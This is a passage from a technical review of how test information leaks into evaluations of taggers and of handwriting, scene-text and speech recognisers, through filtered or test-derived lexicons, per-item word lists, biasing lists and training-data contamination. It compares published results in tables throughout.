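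Banko and Moore then filtered the lexicon. They removed a tag from a word's entry if it accounted for less than a certain share of that word's occurrences, and chose the threshold on held-out data. Accuracy, in per cent of test words, rose by 17 to 22 points:

| Tagger | Unfiltered lexicon | Filtered lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Merialdo's HMM | 71.9 | 93.9 |
| HMM using context on both sides | 76.9 | 94.0 |
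| Kupiec's HMM with word classes | 77.1 | 95.9 |
| Brill's rule learner | 77.2 | 95.9 |
| HMM with both-sided context and word classes | 77.2 | 95.9 |

By comparison, a new training procedure that Banko and Moore proposed in the same paper added 0.4 points to one tagger and 0.7 to another, and made no difference to a third.

Both columns of the table use a word list drawn from the whole Treebank, and they differ only in the filtering. Banko and Moore did not run a lexicon drawn from the training sections alone, so the table does not show the effect of leaked test words. The filtering is a form of supervision because it requires counts of how often each word has each tag, which come from annotated text or from an editor who does the same job by hand. These counts are very informative. A supervised tagger that always picks a word's most frequent tag got 92.2% of the same test right.

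The test-derived word list probably mattered much less. Without it, some test words would have had no entry, and some listed words would have lacked the tag they needed. But most words in a newspaper article also occur in earlier articles, so this would have affected only a small part of the test. Some test data may also have leaked through the filter. Banko and Moore say in one place that the tag counts came from the tagged Treebank and in another that they came from the training set, so it is unclear whether the counts included the test sections.

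The earlier figures were so much better partly because of unreported filtering. Banko and Moore learned from Eric Brill, who invented the rule learner in their comparison, that earlier versions of it had used a lexicon with restricted tags. Brill had reported 95.1% on the Treebank, but the same method reached only 77.2% with the unfiltered lexicon. Someone who tested a new tagger with a full lexicon and compared it with Brill's figure would have wrongly concluded that the new method was far worse. The older studies also used different corpora, tag sets and test splits, so their results would have been hard to compare in any case.

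Wang and Schuurmans objected to the filtering itself. A rare tag is often correct, and an ordinary dictionary would list it. Filtering throws this knowledge away and replaces it with information that takes annotated text to obtain, which defeats much of the purpose of unsupervised learning. They kept the full Treebank lexicon and tried to improve the training instead, but reported every method with a reduced lexicon as well, from which they had removed each word's tags with a probability below 10%. These are their error rates in per cent:

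| Training method | Full lexicon | Reduced lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.7 | 6.2 |
| Similar probabilities for similar words | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| Fixed overall tag frequencies | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Both | 10.0 | 5.3 |

With ordinary training, the choice of lexicon made a difference of 12.5 points. When Wang and Schuurmans forced the tagger to use each tag about as often as it occurs, the difference shrank to 3.6 points, so much of the apparent need for a filtered lexicon came from poor training. However, this constraint introduced a small leak, because the 45 tag frequencies came from the entire Treebank, including the test sections. A weaker form of the constraint left the error rate at 14.1%.

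The ranking of the methods also depends on the lexicon. Fixed tag frequencies alone do best with the full lexicon, and the combination does best with the reduced one. If a paper had reported results for only one lexicon, the method it recommended would have depended on which one it used. The choice of lexicon matters much less in practice now, since taggers usually learn from annotated sentences and don't need a list of permitted tags. But the case is still a good example of how an unreported step in building a lexicon can affect results more than the choice of method.

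### Too optimistic and too pessimistic

Building the word list from the training data alone would fix a leak, but with a small training set it creates the opposite error. *Updating the Silent Speech Challenge Benchmark with Deep Learning* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem for a recogniser that works without sound. Its input is ultrasound images of the tongue and video of the lips, recorded while one English speaker silently mouthed 2,342 sentences. The test consists of 100 further sentences, totalling 1,023 words, from a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

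The benchmark's language model has a closed vocabulary, derived from a fixed 5,000-word subset of the same newspaper text. The test sentences came from material that this vocabulary was known to cover, so the effect is similar to taking the word list from the test sentences themselves, although nobody did that here. Ji and colleagues point out that a closed vocabulary tends to make the WER look lower than the system could attain in practice. A lexicon taken only from a small training set has the opposite bias, because it may lack ordinary words that any finished product would include, and the recogniser then makes errors that a larger lexicon would have prevented.

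They responded by running the recogniser with a second language model, less closely tied to the task, that also drew on other newspapers, news agency reports and journalists' dictation. The WER was 6.45% with the original model and 11.44% with the broader one, or 66 errors against about 117 in this small test. The gap was similar (7.72% against 13.98%) with another way of compressing the images. The paper's abstract gives the lower figure, 6.4%, next to the 17.4% of the original benchmark from 2010, which used the same language model. That comparison is a fair measure of progress on the benchmark, but 11.44% is the safer estimate of how well silent speech recognition works on new sentences.

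The five-point difference between the two runs does not isolate the effect of the closed vocabulary, because the language models also favour different word sequences. Ji and colleagues do not report how many test words the broader model lacks. They also did not try a lexicon built only from the training sentences, so they argue for the pessimistic bias without measuring it. Their argument is still sound, and it explains why a rule of "no test words" is not enough to make a lexicon fair. For general English, a fair lexicon is a large dictionary built without the test set, like that of Rossenbach and colleagues.

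### Handwriting with the test's own vocabulary

In *Word Beam Search*, Scheidl, Fiel and Sablatnig introduced a decoder that restricts words to a dictionary but leaves numbers and punctuation free. They tested it on two handwriting collections: IAM, modern English written by several hundred people, and Bentham, a set of historical manuscripts. For each collection, they decoded the same network output with two dictionaries and compared the results. One dictionary contained only the words of the test text, 3,707 for IAM and 1,911 for Bentham. The other combined the training text with a public list of 370,099 English words. They describe the test-text dictionary as the best case and the other as very rudimentary, and expect results in practice to lie between the two.

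Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu (2023), in *CNN-BiLSTM model for English Handwriting Recognition*, used the same decoder with a stronger network and tried five lexicons on IAM's validation set. The WER was 12.71% with the 7,845 words of the training text. Adding a million-word corpus of American English and a collection of Wikipedia articles increased the lexicon to 82,449 words and lowered the WER to 11.70%. With only the 2,251 words of the validation text, the WER was 6.35%.

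Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Handwritten Paragraph Text Recognition System*, added the decoder to an existing network that reads whole paragraphs. They too tried several dictionaries on the IAM test set, but all of them contained the test text. The smallest contained only that text, and the largest also contained the rest of the IAM text and the public list of about 370,000 words that Scheidl and colleagues had used.

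The table lists the WERs in per cent. The rows come from different networks, and one row uses a different part of IAM, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Test material | No lexicon | Large lexicon without the test text | Large lexicon with the test text | Test text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM, Scheidl and colleagues | 29.07 | 23.67 | – | 10.15 |
| Bentham, Scheidl and colleagues | 17.06 | 13.87 | – | 7.50 |
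| IAM validation set, Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu | – | 11.70 | – | 6.35 |
| IAM, Kumari and colleagues | 14.55 | – | 12.19 | 8.29 |

Replacing a large independent lexicon with the vocabulary of the evaluated text removed about half of the errors (57%, 46% and 46%) in the three rows that allow the comparison. An independent lexicon helped much less. On IAM, Scheidl and colleagues' network improved by 5.4 points with the large dictionary and by 18.9 with the test-text dictionary. In Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu's experiments, adding nearly 75,000 words from outside sources improved the result by one point, and switching to the validation text improved it by another 5.35.

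Better coverage explains only part of this. In the bottom row, coverage is 100% with both dictionaries, yet the WER falls from 12.19% to 8.29% when the dictionary is limited to words in the test text. This 3.9-point gain comes from having fewer wrong words to choose from, which was also the main effect on the Academia Sinica corpus. The effect should also be present in the other rows, where the evaluated text has far fewer distinct words than the general lexicon.

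Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu's decoder also used a language model of word pairs when they produced their figures. The decoder normally builds this model from the same text as the lexicon. If it did so here, the validation run had information about which words follow each other as well as which words occur. Scheidl and colleagues' results suggest that the word-pair information matters less than the word list. With the test text as source and a narrower search, adding word-pair statistics lowered the WER from 11.01% to 9.77% on IAM and from 7.90% to 7.08% on Bentham.

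Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu also list an OOV figure for each lexicon, 0.54 for the training text and 0.13 for the largest combination, without giving a unit. The figures may be shares of distinct words. They can't be shares of running words, because a decoder restricted to listed words could not have reached a WER of 12.71% if 54% of the running words had been missing. They are also unlikely to be percentages, since a lexicon of under 8,000 words would normally miss far more than 0.54% of English text. The table shows the direction of the effect, but a reader can't use it to work out how many errors each missing word caused.

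### A diagnostic and a claimed record

All three studies disclosed where their dictionaries came from, but they used the leaked results differently. Scheidl and colleagues wanted to compare decoders on identical network output and said they weren't trying to beat the best published results. Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu noted that a lexicon with no missing words is impossible in real use, then ran their test-set experiments with the training text and the two outside corpora.

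Kumari and colleagues used a dictionary built from the test text in their main condition. In their abstract, they report state-of-the-art WERs of 8.29% on IAM, 2.94% on the French letters of RIMES and 7.35% on the German documents of READ-2016. The previous best figures in their comparison were 14.55%, 6.72% and 13.94%, all from the network they had built on, without a dictionary. The abstract attributes the improvement to the new combination of network and decoder. They explain only in the results section that the test dictionary consisted of the text in the test set.

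A user of this system would probably see a much smaller improvement than the 6.3 points the abstract implies. Even the largest dictionary contained every test word, so its 12.19% error rate on IAM is still optimistic for a general lexicon of that size, and the gain over the original 14.55% would be at most about 2.4 points. Errors rose by almost half, from 8.29% to 12.19%, with larger dictionaries, even though the test words were always available. Kumari and colleagues nevertheless treat this increase as modest and take it as a sign that the decoder is robust.

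When the network is too unsure of the letters, a dictionary can make the output worse. In one example of failure from Scheidl and colleagues, the network alone read the handwritten word "quoted" as "geoted", which a reader could probably decipher. With the dictionary, the output was "potentialities". Because a lexicon corrects some near misses and turns others into completely wrong words, WER and character error rate can change by different amounts. On IAM, their large dictionary cut the WER by 5.4 points but the character error rate only from 8.77% to 8.25%. The test-text dictionary brought the character error rate down to 4.86%.

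### When closing the vocabulary gains little

Leaked text has less effect when the system can't use it to restrict its choice of words. Scheidl and colleagues also ran an ordinary search that builds its output letter by letter and uses a language model of letter sequences. Building that model from the test set's text instead of the training set and word list lowered the WER by about one point on IAM, from 28.27% to 27.32%, and by half a point on Bentham. Using the same leaked text as a dictionary had lowered the WER on IAM by more than 13 points.

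Adding the missing test words to a full dictionary is also a smaller change than discarding the dictionary. *Document Image Processing* (2018), a collection edited by Kavallieratou and Likforman-Sulem, includes such an experiment on Rodrigo, a sixteenth-century Spanish manuscript. Of the 55,195 words in the test set, 4,918 (8.9%) do not occur in the training text. A whole-word recogniser had a WER of 43.3%. The experimenters then closed the vocabulary by adding all the missing words to the language model, each with its own probability but no information about which words occur next to it.

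The recogniser got 34.7% of the added words right. These words make up 8.9% of the test, so getting that share right accounts for about three points of WER. The total gain can't have been more than about six points, because every WER in the experiment, with open or closed vocabulary, lies between 37% and 44%. The improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than the halving seen on IAM. The incorrect alternatives all stayed in the dictionary, and a recogniser that misreads four words in ten will misread many of the new ones too.

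The Rodrigo experiments included a second recogniser, with a language model of ten-character sequences, which can produce words that are not in its training text. With an open vocabulary, its WER was 39.8%, and it recognised 18.3% of the OOV words correctly. Closing the vocabulary raised the accuracy on those words to 29.6%, below the whole-word recogniser's 34.7%. An evaluator who looked only at the closed condition would have preferred the whole-word system for rare words, but the character-based system does better in the open condition, which is the realistic one. Its character error rate without any test words in the vocabulary was lower than the whole-word system's with all of them included.

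Handwriting research had already begun to move in this direction. In *Open Vocabulary Handwriting Recognition Using Combined Word-Level and Character-Level Language Models*, Kozielski, Rybach and colleagues (2013) kept a word-level language model but added a character-level one to detect and spell out words missing from the list. This gave a WER of 17.3% on IAM, compared with 22.2% for a closed-vocabulary recogniser, which could output only listed words. The gain of 4.9 points is in the same range as those from leaked vocabulary, but it should carry over to new pages because it comes from the ability to spell unlisted words. Later networks used no word list, including the one that Kumari and colleagues extended, which reached its 14.55% by reading letter by letter.

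## Word lists supplied for each test item

Some tests give the recogniser a separate word list for every image or recording, with the right answer on it. This leaks more information than a single list shared across the whole test, because it also reveals which of the test's words belong to which item. If the list for a photograph has fifty words, the recogniser only has to pick the best match among them.

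### Choosing from fifty words

A blind guess is right 2% of the time with a list of 50 words and 1% of the time with a list of 100. These chance levels understate how much the list helps. There are 676 possible pairs of letters, so a recogniser that can make out only the first two letters of a shop sign will often find just one matching entry in a list of 50. If it can make out only the length of the word, and seven entries have that length, a guess among them will be right one time in seven.

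The choice of distractors, the wrong words on the list, can matter more than their number. If a sign reads "HOTEL" and the other entries are words like "PHARMACY" and "EXIT", even a poor reading leads to the right answer. If they include "MOTEL", "HOSTEL" and "HOTELS", the recogniser has to get every letter right. Suppose a recogniser overlooks a one-letter difference with probability 0.4. By Xue and Govindaraju's formula, it gets about 96% of words right if the 50 entries differ from each other by five letters on average, and 53% if they differ by two. Chance is 2% in both cases.

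Lists of this kind were once standard in research on scene text, the writing on signs and shopfronts in photographs. Shi, Bai and Yao (2015), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*, tested a network, CRNN, with and without them. Without a list, CRNN takes the most probable letter at each step across the image, but when given one it calculates the probability of every entry and returns the most probable. That would take too long for a dictionary of 50,000 words, so CRNN scores only the entries within three single-letter edits of the word it reads without the list.

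The table gives the percentage of word images that CRNN read correctly. IIIT5k is a collection of word images from the web, and Street View Text is a collection from Google Street View.

| Test set | 50 words per image | 1,000 words per image | All lists combined | 50,000-word dictionary | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5k | 97.6 | 94.4 | – | – | 78.2 |
| Street View Text | 96.4 | – | – | – | 80.8 |
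| ICDAR 2003 | 98.7 | – | 97.6 | 95.5 | 89.4 |

The 50-word lists removed between 81% and 89% of the errors. An ordinary spell-checking dictionary removed more than half of the errors on the ICDAR 2003 images, so at least on those images, some of the gain was available without any leak. That dictionary must have covered at least 95.5% of the test words, since accuracy can't exceed coverage. It would help less on signs with unusual names.

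A short list can also hide real differences between recognisers. In *Deep Structured Output Learning for Unconstrained Text Recognition* (2014), Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues compared a network that predicts each letter separately with one that also looks for common letter combinations. Without a list, the second network was 3.7 points better on both Street View Text (71.7% against 68.0%) and ICDAR 2003 (89.6% against 85.9%). With 50-word lists, the first network was better by 0.3 points on Street View Text (about two images) and 0.7 points on ICDAR 2003 (about six images). This is probably because the list already rules out implausible letter combinations, so learning to avoid them no longer gives the second network an advantage.

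### The ICDAR 2015 contest

The same effect appeared on a larger scale in a contest held for the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR). *ICDAR 2015 Competition on Robust Reading* (Karatzas, Gomez-Bigorda and colleagues, 2015) describes a new challenge that used pictures taken with Google Glass, a head-worn camera, by wearers who had not aimed at the text. The challenge had 1,000 training images and 500 test images, all from Singapore. Systems had to find and read each word. An answer counted if its text matched exactly and its outline overlapped the true outline by more than 50%, measured as shared area divided by combined area.

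The organisers supplied three vocabularies:

- Strong: 100 words for each image, consisting of all the words in that image and distractors from other images.
- Weak: all the words in the test set.
- Generic: about 90,000 words from an existing collection of artificial word images.

None of these lists contained the prices, web addresses or dates that systems still had to read. Entrants had to submit results with the Strong lists and could also submit results with the other two. The table gives F-scores in per cent.

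| System | Strong | Weak | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stradvision-2 | 43.7 | – | – |
| TextSpotter (baseline) | 35.06 | 19.91 | 15.6 |
| Stradvision-1 | 33.21 | – | – |
| NJU | 32.63 | – | – |
| Beam Search CUNI | 22.14 | 19.8 | 17.46 |
| Deep2Text-MO | 16.77 | 16.77 | 16.77 |
| OpenCV and Tesseract (baseline) | 13.84 | 12.01 | 8.01 |
| Beam Search CUNI +S | 13.26 | 10.85 | 6.86 |

With the Strong lists, the organisers' TextSpotter baseline beat Beam Search CUNI, an entry from Charles University in Prague, by almost 13 points. With the Weak list the two were level, and with the Generic list CUNI was ahead by 1.9 points. From the Strong lists to the Generic list, TextSpotter lost 56% of its score and CUNI lost 21%. Most of TextSpotter's loss was in precision, which dropped from 62% to 18%, while recall dropped from 24% to 14%. The short lists seem to have helped TextSpotter mainly by stopping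 it from returning wrong words.

A lead of 1.9 points on 500 images would be weak evidence alone, and Karatzas and colleagues give no margins of error. But the same two systems swapped ranks when the word list changed in the contest's other scene-text challenge, which used well-aimed photographs. TextSpotter led by 77.0 to 63.2 with the Strong lists and trailed by 54.3 to 56.0 with the Generic list.

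Deep2Text-MO has the same score in every column, so the organisers concluded that it did not use the supplied vocabularies. It came sixth of eight with the Strong lists and second of five with the Generic one. In a third challenge, on digitally created images such as web graphics, the winner depended on which list was supplied. Stradvision-2 came first with 78.1, just ahead of the related system Deep2Text-II with 77.0. Stradvision-2 would have lost by 3 points with the Weak list and by 20 with the Generic list, so a buyer who needed to read unpredictable text would have chosen the wrong system from the official ranking.

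### Using the list to find the text

The contest also had a task in which systems only had to mark where the words were, and a word list can help there too. Text detectors often mistake window frames and leaves for letters. A system can remove most false detections by trying to read each candidate region and discarding those whose reading resembles no listed word.

Karatzas and colleagues noticed that two entries, Stradvision-2 and NJU, had precision above 70%, while most of the others were below 50%. They found that both had filtered their results with the vocabularies supplied for the reading task. The organisers hadn't intended this, but their rules didn't forbid it.

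Stradvision-2 appears to be Stradvision-1 with such a filter added, which makes the pair a useful comparison. All figures are in per cent.

| Task | System | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding words | Stradvision-1 | 53.4 | 46.3 | 49.6 |
| Finding words | Stradvision-2 | 77.5 | 36.7 | 49.8 |
| Finding and reading words | Stradvision-1 | 28.5 | 39.8 | 33.2 |
| Finding and reading words | Stradvision-2 | 67.9 | 32.2 | 43.7 |

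These figures imply that, in the finding task, the filter removed about three quarters of the false detections and a fifth of the correct ones. The F-score barely changed, but the difference put Stradvision-2 in first place. When the systems also had to read the words, the filter more than doubled precision and raised the F-score by 10.5 points. Without it, Stradvision-1 would have finished behind the TextSpotter baseline.

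A person walking through Singapore with a head-mounted camera has no list of the words the camera will capture, so the Strong results don't estimate performance in that use. A company labelling shopfronts on a map might have a directory of the businesses in each street. The directory would be a fair list under the test of availability, but it would lack some of the names on the signs and include businesses that had closed.

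### How scene-text research reports now

Researchers who test recognition on cropped word images have mostly stopped using per-image lists. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) describes the standard measure as word accuracy that ignores capitals and punctuation. Its nine specialised recognisers, including CRNN, score between 89% and 97% on six common test sets with 7,248 images in total. A survey, *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), also gives word accuracy as the main measure for these collections.

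Lists remain common in text spotting, the combined task of finding and reading words. *TiCLS* (2026) reports scores for the three ICDAR 2015 conditions and a score of 79.1% without a lexicon. For Total-Text, a collection with curved writing, the usual conditions are "None" and "Full". *PositionOCR* (2026) defines Full as all the words in the test set. *MEVL-STP* (2026) also uses None and Full, along with the Weak list for ICDAR 2015.

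Strong lists hide large differences between systems. *Do You Need Text Rectification?* (2026) compares published results for several text spotters on ICDAR 2015. PGNet and Mask TextSpotter v3 both score 83.3% with the Strong lists and are within 0.2 points of each other with the Weak list. With the Generic list, PGNet scores 63.5% and Mask TextSpotter v3 scores 74.2%. The paper's own system has the best Generic score, 83.4%, but not the best Strong or Weak score. Its argument that the Generic condition is closer to real use favours its own system but is right, because exhaustive lists are seldom available outside a test.

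### Lists of expected names in speech recognition

Context biasing uses biasing lists, which contain names or terms that the speaker may use. The two main methods are keyword boosting, which raises the scores of listed words during the search, and keyword prompting, which gives the network the list in a text prompt along with the audio.

Many researchers build their word lists using a method from Le, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition with Trie-Based Deep Biasing and Shallow Fusion*. For each LibriSpeech recording, they listed every rare word in the reference transcript, meaning any word outside the 5,000 most common in the training data. They then added 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 distractors, drawn at random from about 209,000 rare words in the training vocabulary. *RLBR* (2026) still follows this method, with up to 1,000 distractors.

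Le and colleagues also split the WER in two. B-WER, the "biased" rate, is the error rate on words that are on the list, and U-WER, the "unbiased" rate, is the error rate on all other words. An inserted word counts towards B-WER if it is on the list and towards U-WER if it isn't. If c is the share of reference words that are on the list, then

WER = c · B-WER + (1 − c) · U-WER

About 11% of the words in the clear LibriSpeech recordings were on the lists. Without the lists, the recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 11.6% on listed words (B-WER), 1.7% on all other words (U-WER) and 2.8% overall. With lists containing the right words and 100 distractors, B-WER fell to 5.7% and overall WER to 2.0%. With 2,000 distractors, B-WER was 7.3% and overall WER was 2.3%. U-WER barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement was on words that the experimenters had copied from the transcript.

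This recipe resembles real use in that most entries on the list go unspoken, but it makes the task too easy. The list includes every rare word in the recording, whereas a user will forget some names and not know others. Random distractors are also easier to reject than the names on a real list, such as those of colleagues or of products from the same company.

Le and colleagues acknowledged that real lists may contain none of the words a speaker says, and also tested lists that were not taken from transcripts. For commands to a voice assistant, the lists held an average of 876 contact names. B-WER fell from 48.3% to 11.7%, and overall WER from 14.4% to 9.2%. For videos, the lists held about 11 words from the title and description, and B-WER fell from 27.2% to 15.7%. Information that a system would really have can therefore produce large gains. However, people often say only a contact's name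 to their assistant, and listed words made up 13.4% of these recordings but only 1.5% of the videos.

Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Earnings-22*, criticise the LibriSpeech lists as artificial and offer a test of 630 15-second clips from companies' conference calls with investors. The "local" list for a clip contains only the names of people, companies and products spoken in it, and the "global" list contains those from the whole call, which is roughly an hour long. Most of the six systems did better with the local lists. The global lists mainly lowered precision, because systems inserted names that nobody had said in the clip. Durmus and colleagues work for a company whose own system is among the six, but this finding holds across competing products.

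The global lists have more realistic distractors than random words, but they still leak. Durmus and colleagues had a language model extract the names from the transcript of the call, so every name they score is on the list. ConEC, an earlier dataset they mention, takes its lists largely from slides, earnings releases and information about the participants. Someone transcribing a call could obtain those documents, which would not always contain the right name.

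### Errors on listed and unlisted words

B-WER and U-WER are most useful where specialised terms are hard and the rest of the speech is easy. Klering, Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset for Evaluating ASR on Specialized Vocabulary*, collected 13,846 English and Portuguese utterances for this purpose, some synthetic and some drawn from literature. They tested three versions of OpenAI's Whisper. On the hardest parts, Whisper got 88% to 90% of the specialised terms wrong, but its error rate on other words was 6% to 19%.

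Klering and colleagues then ran an oracle condition, in which the prompt contained the correct terms. This lowered the error rate on those terms by 50 to 70 percentage points, which they rightly present as an upper bound on what biasing could achieve. If one word in twenty is a specialised term, error rates of 90% on the terms and 6% on everything else give a WER of 10.2%. Lowering the first rate by 60 points brings the WER down to 7.2%. A reader who saw only the two totals would think the system had become somewhat better at everything, when the whole improvement came from the terms supplied in the prompt.

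A system can also receive the answers and make little use of them. *ProfASR-Bench* (Piskala, 2025) tested professional speech from finance, medicine, law and technology with several kinds of prompt, including the correct transcript. Even the correct transcript produced little or no change in average WER and only modest gains on names and technical terms. Misleading prompts did no consistent harm either.

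Model size may explain much of the difference between the two results. Piskala used the three smallest Whisper models and a 3-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, all on synthetic speech, whereas Klering and colleagues used medium and large versions of Whisper. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) also found no benefit from descriptive prompts, which it tested on real oral-history interviews, but notes that this result doesn't apply to word lists that act directly on the search. A prompt that contained test words therefore may not have improved the score, and finding out requires running the system without those words.

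### Lists without the right word

Most research lists always include the right word, so they can't show what happens when a user's list lacks it. *How to Recognize New Words* tests this by comparing three speech LLMs (large language models that accept audio as well as text) with two ways of adding a biasing list to Whisper. Each system ran with and without the current recording's rare words on its list, and with up to 250 distractors. The table gives error rates in per cent on the rare words of Earnings-21, another set of company calls.

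| System | No list | Right words only | Right words and 250 distractors | 250 distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 18.7 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 22.0 |
| Whisper, method B | 18.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8 | 13.1 | 18.4 | 26.3 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 22.6 |

The distractors came from the rare words of other recordings in the same test, and Earnings-21 has only 251 different rare words. With 250 distractors, each recording therefore has nearly the same list, the rare vocabulary of the whole test. Comparing the second and third columns of figures shows how much more a list for one item leaks than a list for the entire test. The difference is 7 points for VibeVoice-ASR but negligible for method A, which uses only the most relevant entry in the list.

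As in the ICDAR contest, the ranking depends on the word list. On Yodas, a collection of YouTube recordings, VibeVoice-ASR had the lowest error rate of the five on rare words when its list contained only the correct words, at 4.2% against 5.7% for method B. With 250 distractors added, its error rate rose to 27.9% and method B's to 6.7%.

The two Whisper systems did worse with a list that lacked the right word than with no list. Method B's overall WER on Earnings-21 was 13.5% without a list, 13.2% with the right words and 250 distractors, and 16.0% with the distractors alone. By these figures, a list of that length lowers its WER only if it contains the right words for at least 88% of the recordings. The threshold for method A is about 41%, because it gains more from the right words and loses less when they are missing. Every recording in this test contained at least one rare word. Many sentences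 in ordinary speech contain none, and on those a list can only add errors for these two systems or have no effect. The speech LLMs made fewer errors with 250 wrong words than with no list, perhaps because the names indicated that the recording was a business call.

The order of the entries can leak information too. The speech LLMs did better when the right word was near the start of the prompt, so the experimenters sorted every list alphabetically. Putting the right words before the distractors gives these systems an advantage that no user could give them.

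Other recent tests measure the harm differently. In *LaSR* (2026), a list of 1,000 terms lowered the base model's overall WER from 6.25% to 5.81%, but a list of 2,000 raised it to 9.33%. The error rate on the terms themselves fell from 20.4% to 15.4% with the shorter list and to 16.2% with the longer one, so reporting only that rate would have hidden the rise in overall WER. *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (2025) measures false insertions in Chinese speech using a list of 414 personal names, relatively few of which occur in the test. *Lightweight Prompt Biasing for Contextualized End-to-End ASR Systems* (2025) uses a separate collection of 7.6 million words to check whether irrelevant context raises the WER.

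Even a list with only correct entries can cause transcription errors. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, the only listed name was "Sify", an Indian company. Whisper transcribed the start of a sentence, then repeated the name more than a dozen times and omitted the rest of the sentence. In another example, OpenAI's commercial service got all the names right but returned the English speech in Swedish.

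A system can also shorten a long list itself. *How to Recognize New Words* used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each word on the list occurred in the recording. This kept 94% to 99% of the right words and cut the lists to between one and four entries on average. On Yodas with 250 distractors, VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on rare words fell from 27.9% to 8.7%. The shortened list is about as small as one copied from the transcript, but the system derives it from the audio, which requires a separate pass over the recording for every entry.

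## Test text in the training material

A recogniser can benefit from test text even without a word list. If its language model was trained on the test sentences, the model gives them higher probabilities than it gives similar unseen sentences, which biases the search towards them.

A small rise in probability corrects an error only if the right answer already scored almost as high as the wrong one. For the smudged surname in the handwritten letter, the network gave "Bird" 0.4 and "Aird", the correct name, 0.35. Suppose the language model has full weight (λ = 1) and gives both names the same probability after "we met". The search then returns "Bird". If the letter was in the training text, and this raised the probability of "Aird" by more than 14%, the search returns "Aird" instead. But if the language model normally gives "Bird" fifty times the probability of "Aird", the leak has to multiply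 the probability of "Aird" by more than 57.

Leaked training text includes the word order of the test text, which a list of test words lacks, but it does not rule out any wrong word as the list does. It is also much harder to find, because nobody can read the hundreds of billions of words used to train a large language model, and many developers keep their training text secret.

Test text can also leak through the implicit language model of an encoder-decoder network, even without a separate language model. A network trained on both the test recordings and their transcripts may have memorized the transcripts.

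### Inputs, answers, pairs and near-duplicates

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leaked information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. They sort cases by what happened to the test items before they entered the training data. Their examples are summaries and exam-style questions, so the last column of this table applies the categories to recognition.

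| What leaks | Name in the taxonomy | Example in recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Transductive learning (not contamination) | Test recordings without transcripts |
| Answers only | Masking | The book the speakers read aloud |
| Inputs with answers | Verbatim if the whole test set leaks, selection if a part does | Test recordings with their transcripts |
| Altered copies | Noising | Another edition of the book |
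| Copies with extra material | Augmenting | Test transcripts with an editor's notes |

Another category, distribution, covers test items scattered among unrelated documents. One leak can belong to several categories. An audiobook's source text, for example, contains the words of the test transcripts without the audio, has capitals and punctuation that the transcripts lack, and surrounds the test sentences with the rest of the book.

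Some earlier researchers counted leaked inputs as contamination. For recognition, whether the inputs would be available before transcription is a more useful criterion than either definition. An archive transcribing its own documents has all the page images beforehand and may fairly let the system adapt to them, but a dictation program can't train on speech that nobody has spoken yet. Palavalli and colleagues make one exception to their rule, for tasks where the input is also the answer, such as measuring how well a language model predicts a set of sentences. This exception covers test transcripts in a language model's training text.

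They also measured how several types of leak affected GPT-2 Large, an older language model. They trained it further on the leaked material, then on the ordinary training questions, and tested it. For comparison, they repeated each run with the same amount of similar material that was not in the test. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, which has questions about encyclopedia passages, and on the Children's Book Test (CBT). Without extra material, the model scored 41.8 on SQuAD and 19.4 on CBT.

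| Extra training material | SQuAD, test items | SQuAD, similar items | CBT, test items | CBT, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and answer | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Question and answer only | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Passage, question and machine-written answer | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |

On SQuAD, leaking the complete test items raised the score by 11.6 points, but training on similar items that were not in the test raised it by 10.7. The 0.9-point difference is about the size of the variation between training runs. On CBT, the leak raised the score by 7.9 points more than similar material did. In both cases, a comparison with the untouched model alone would have attributed the whole gain to leakage. Leaking the items without their passages lowered the score on SQuAD but raised it on CBT, so there is no general rule for how much partial leaks matter.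 All of the leaked material came near the end of training, when a model has little time to forget it.

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) criticises a published speech recognition model whose documentation lists the 13-hour All Swiss German Dialects Test Set among the data it was "trained and evaluated on". The wording is slightly ambiguous, but it may mean that the model was trained on every test recording together with its transcript.

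Another Swiss German system had a WER of 12.1% on the STT4SG-350 test set. It was trained on about 1,033 hours of speech, 502 of them from the group that made the test. No test sentence occurs in that training data, so this is not contamination. But the system has learned the group's transcription conventions, so its score probably overstates how well it would agree with other transcribers. The test set has 24,605 recordings but only 3,515 different sentences, each recorded in seven dialect regions. If one of those sentences were in a language model's training text, it would affect seven test items.

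### LibriSpeech and Common Voice in the Pile

The most thorough study of leaked text in speech recognition is *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025). The group, from Samsung, searched the Pile, a public text collection that many language models have trained on, for sentences from two popular tests, LibriSpeech and Common Voice. The texts of LibriSpeech's audiobooks come from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and many of the sentences that volunteers read aloud for Common Voice come from Wikipedia. The Pile includes both Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia.

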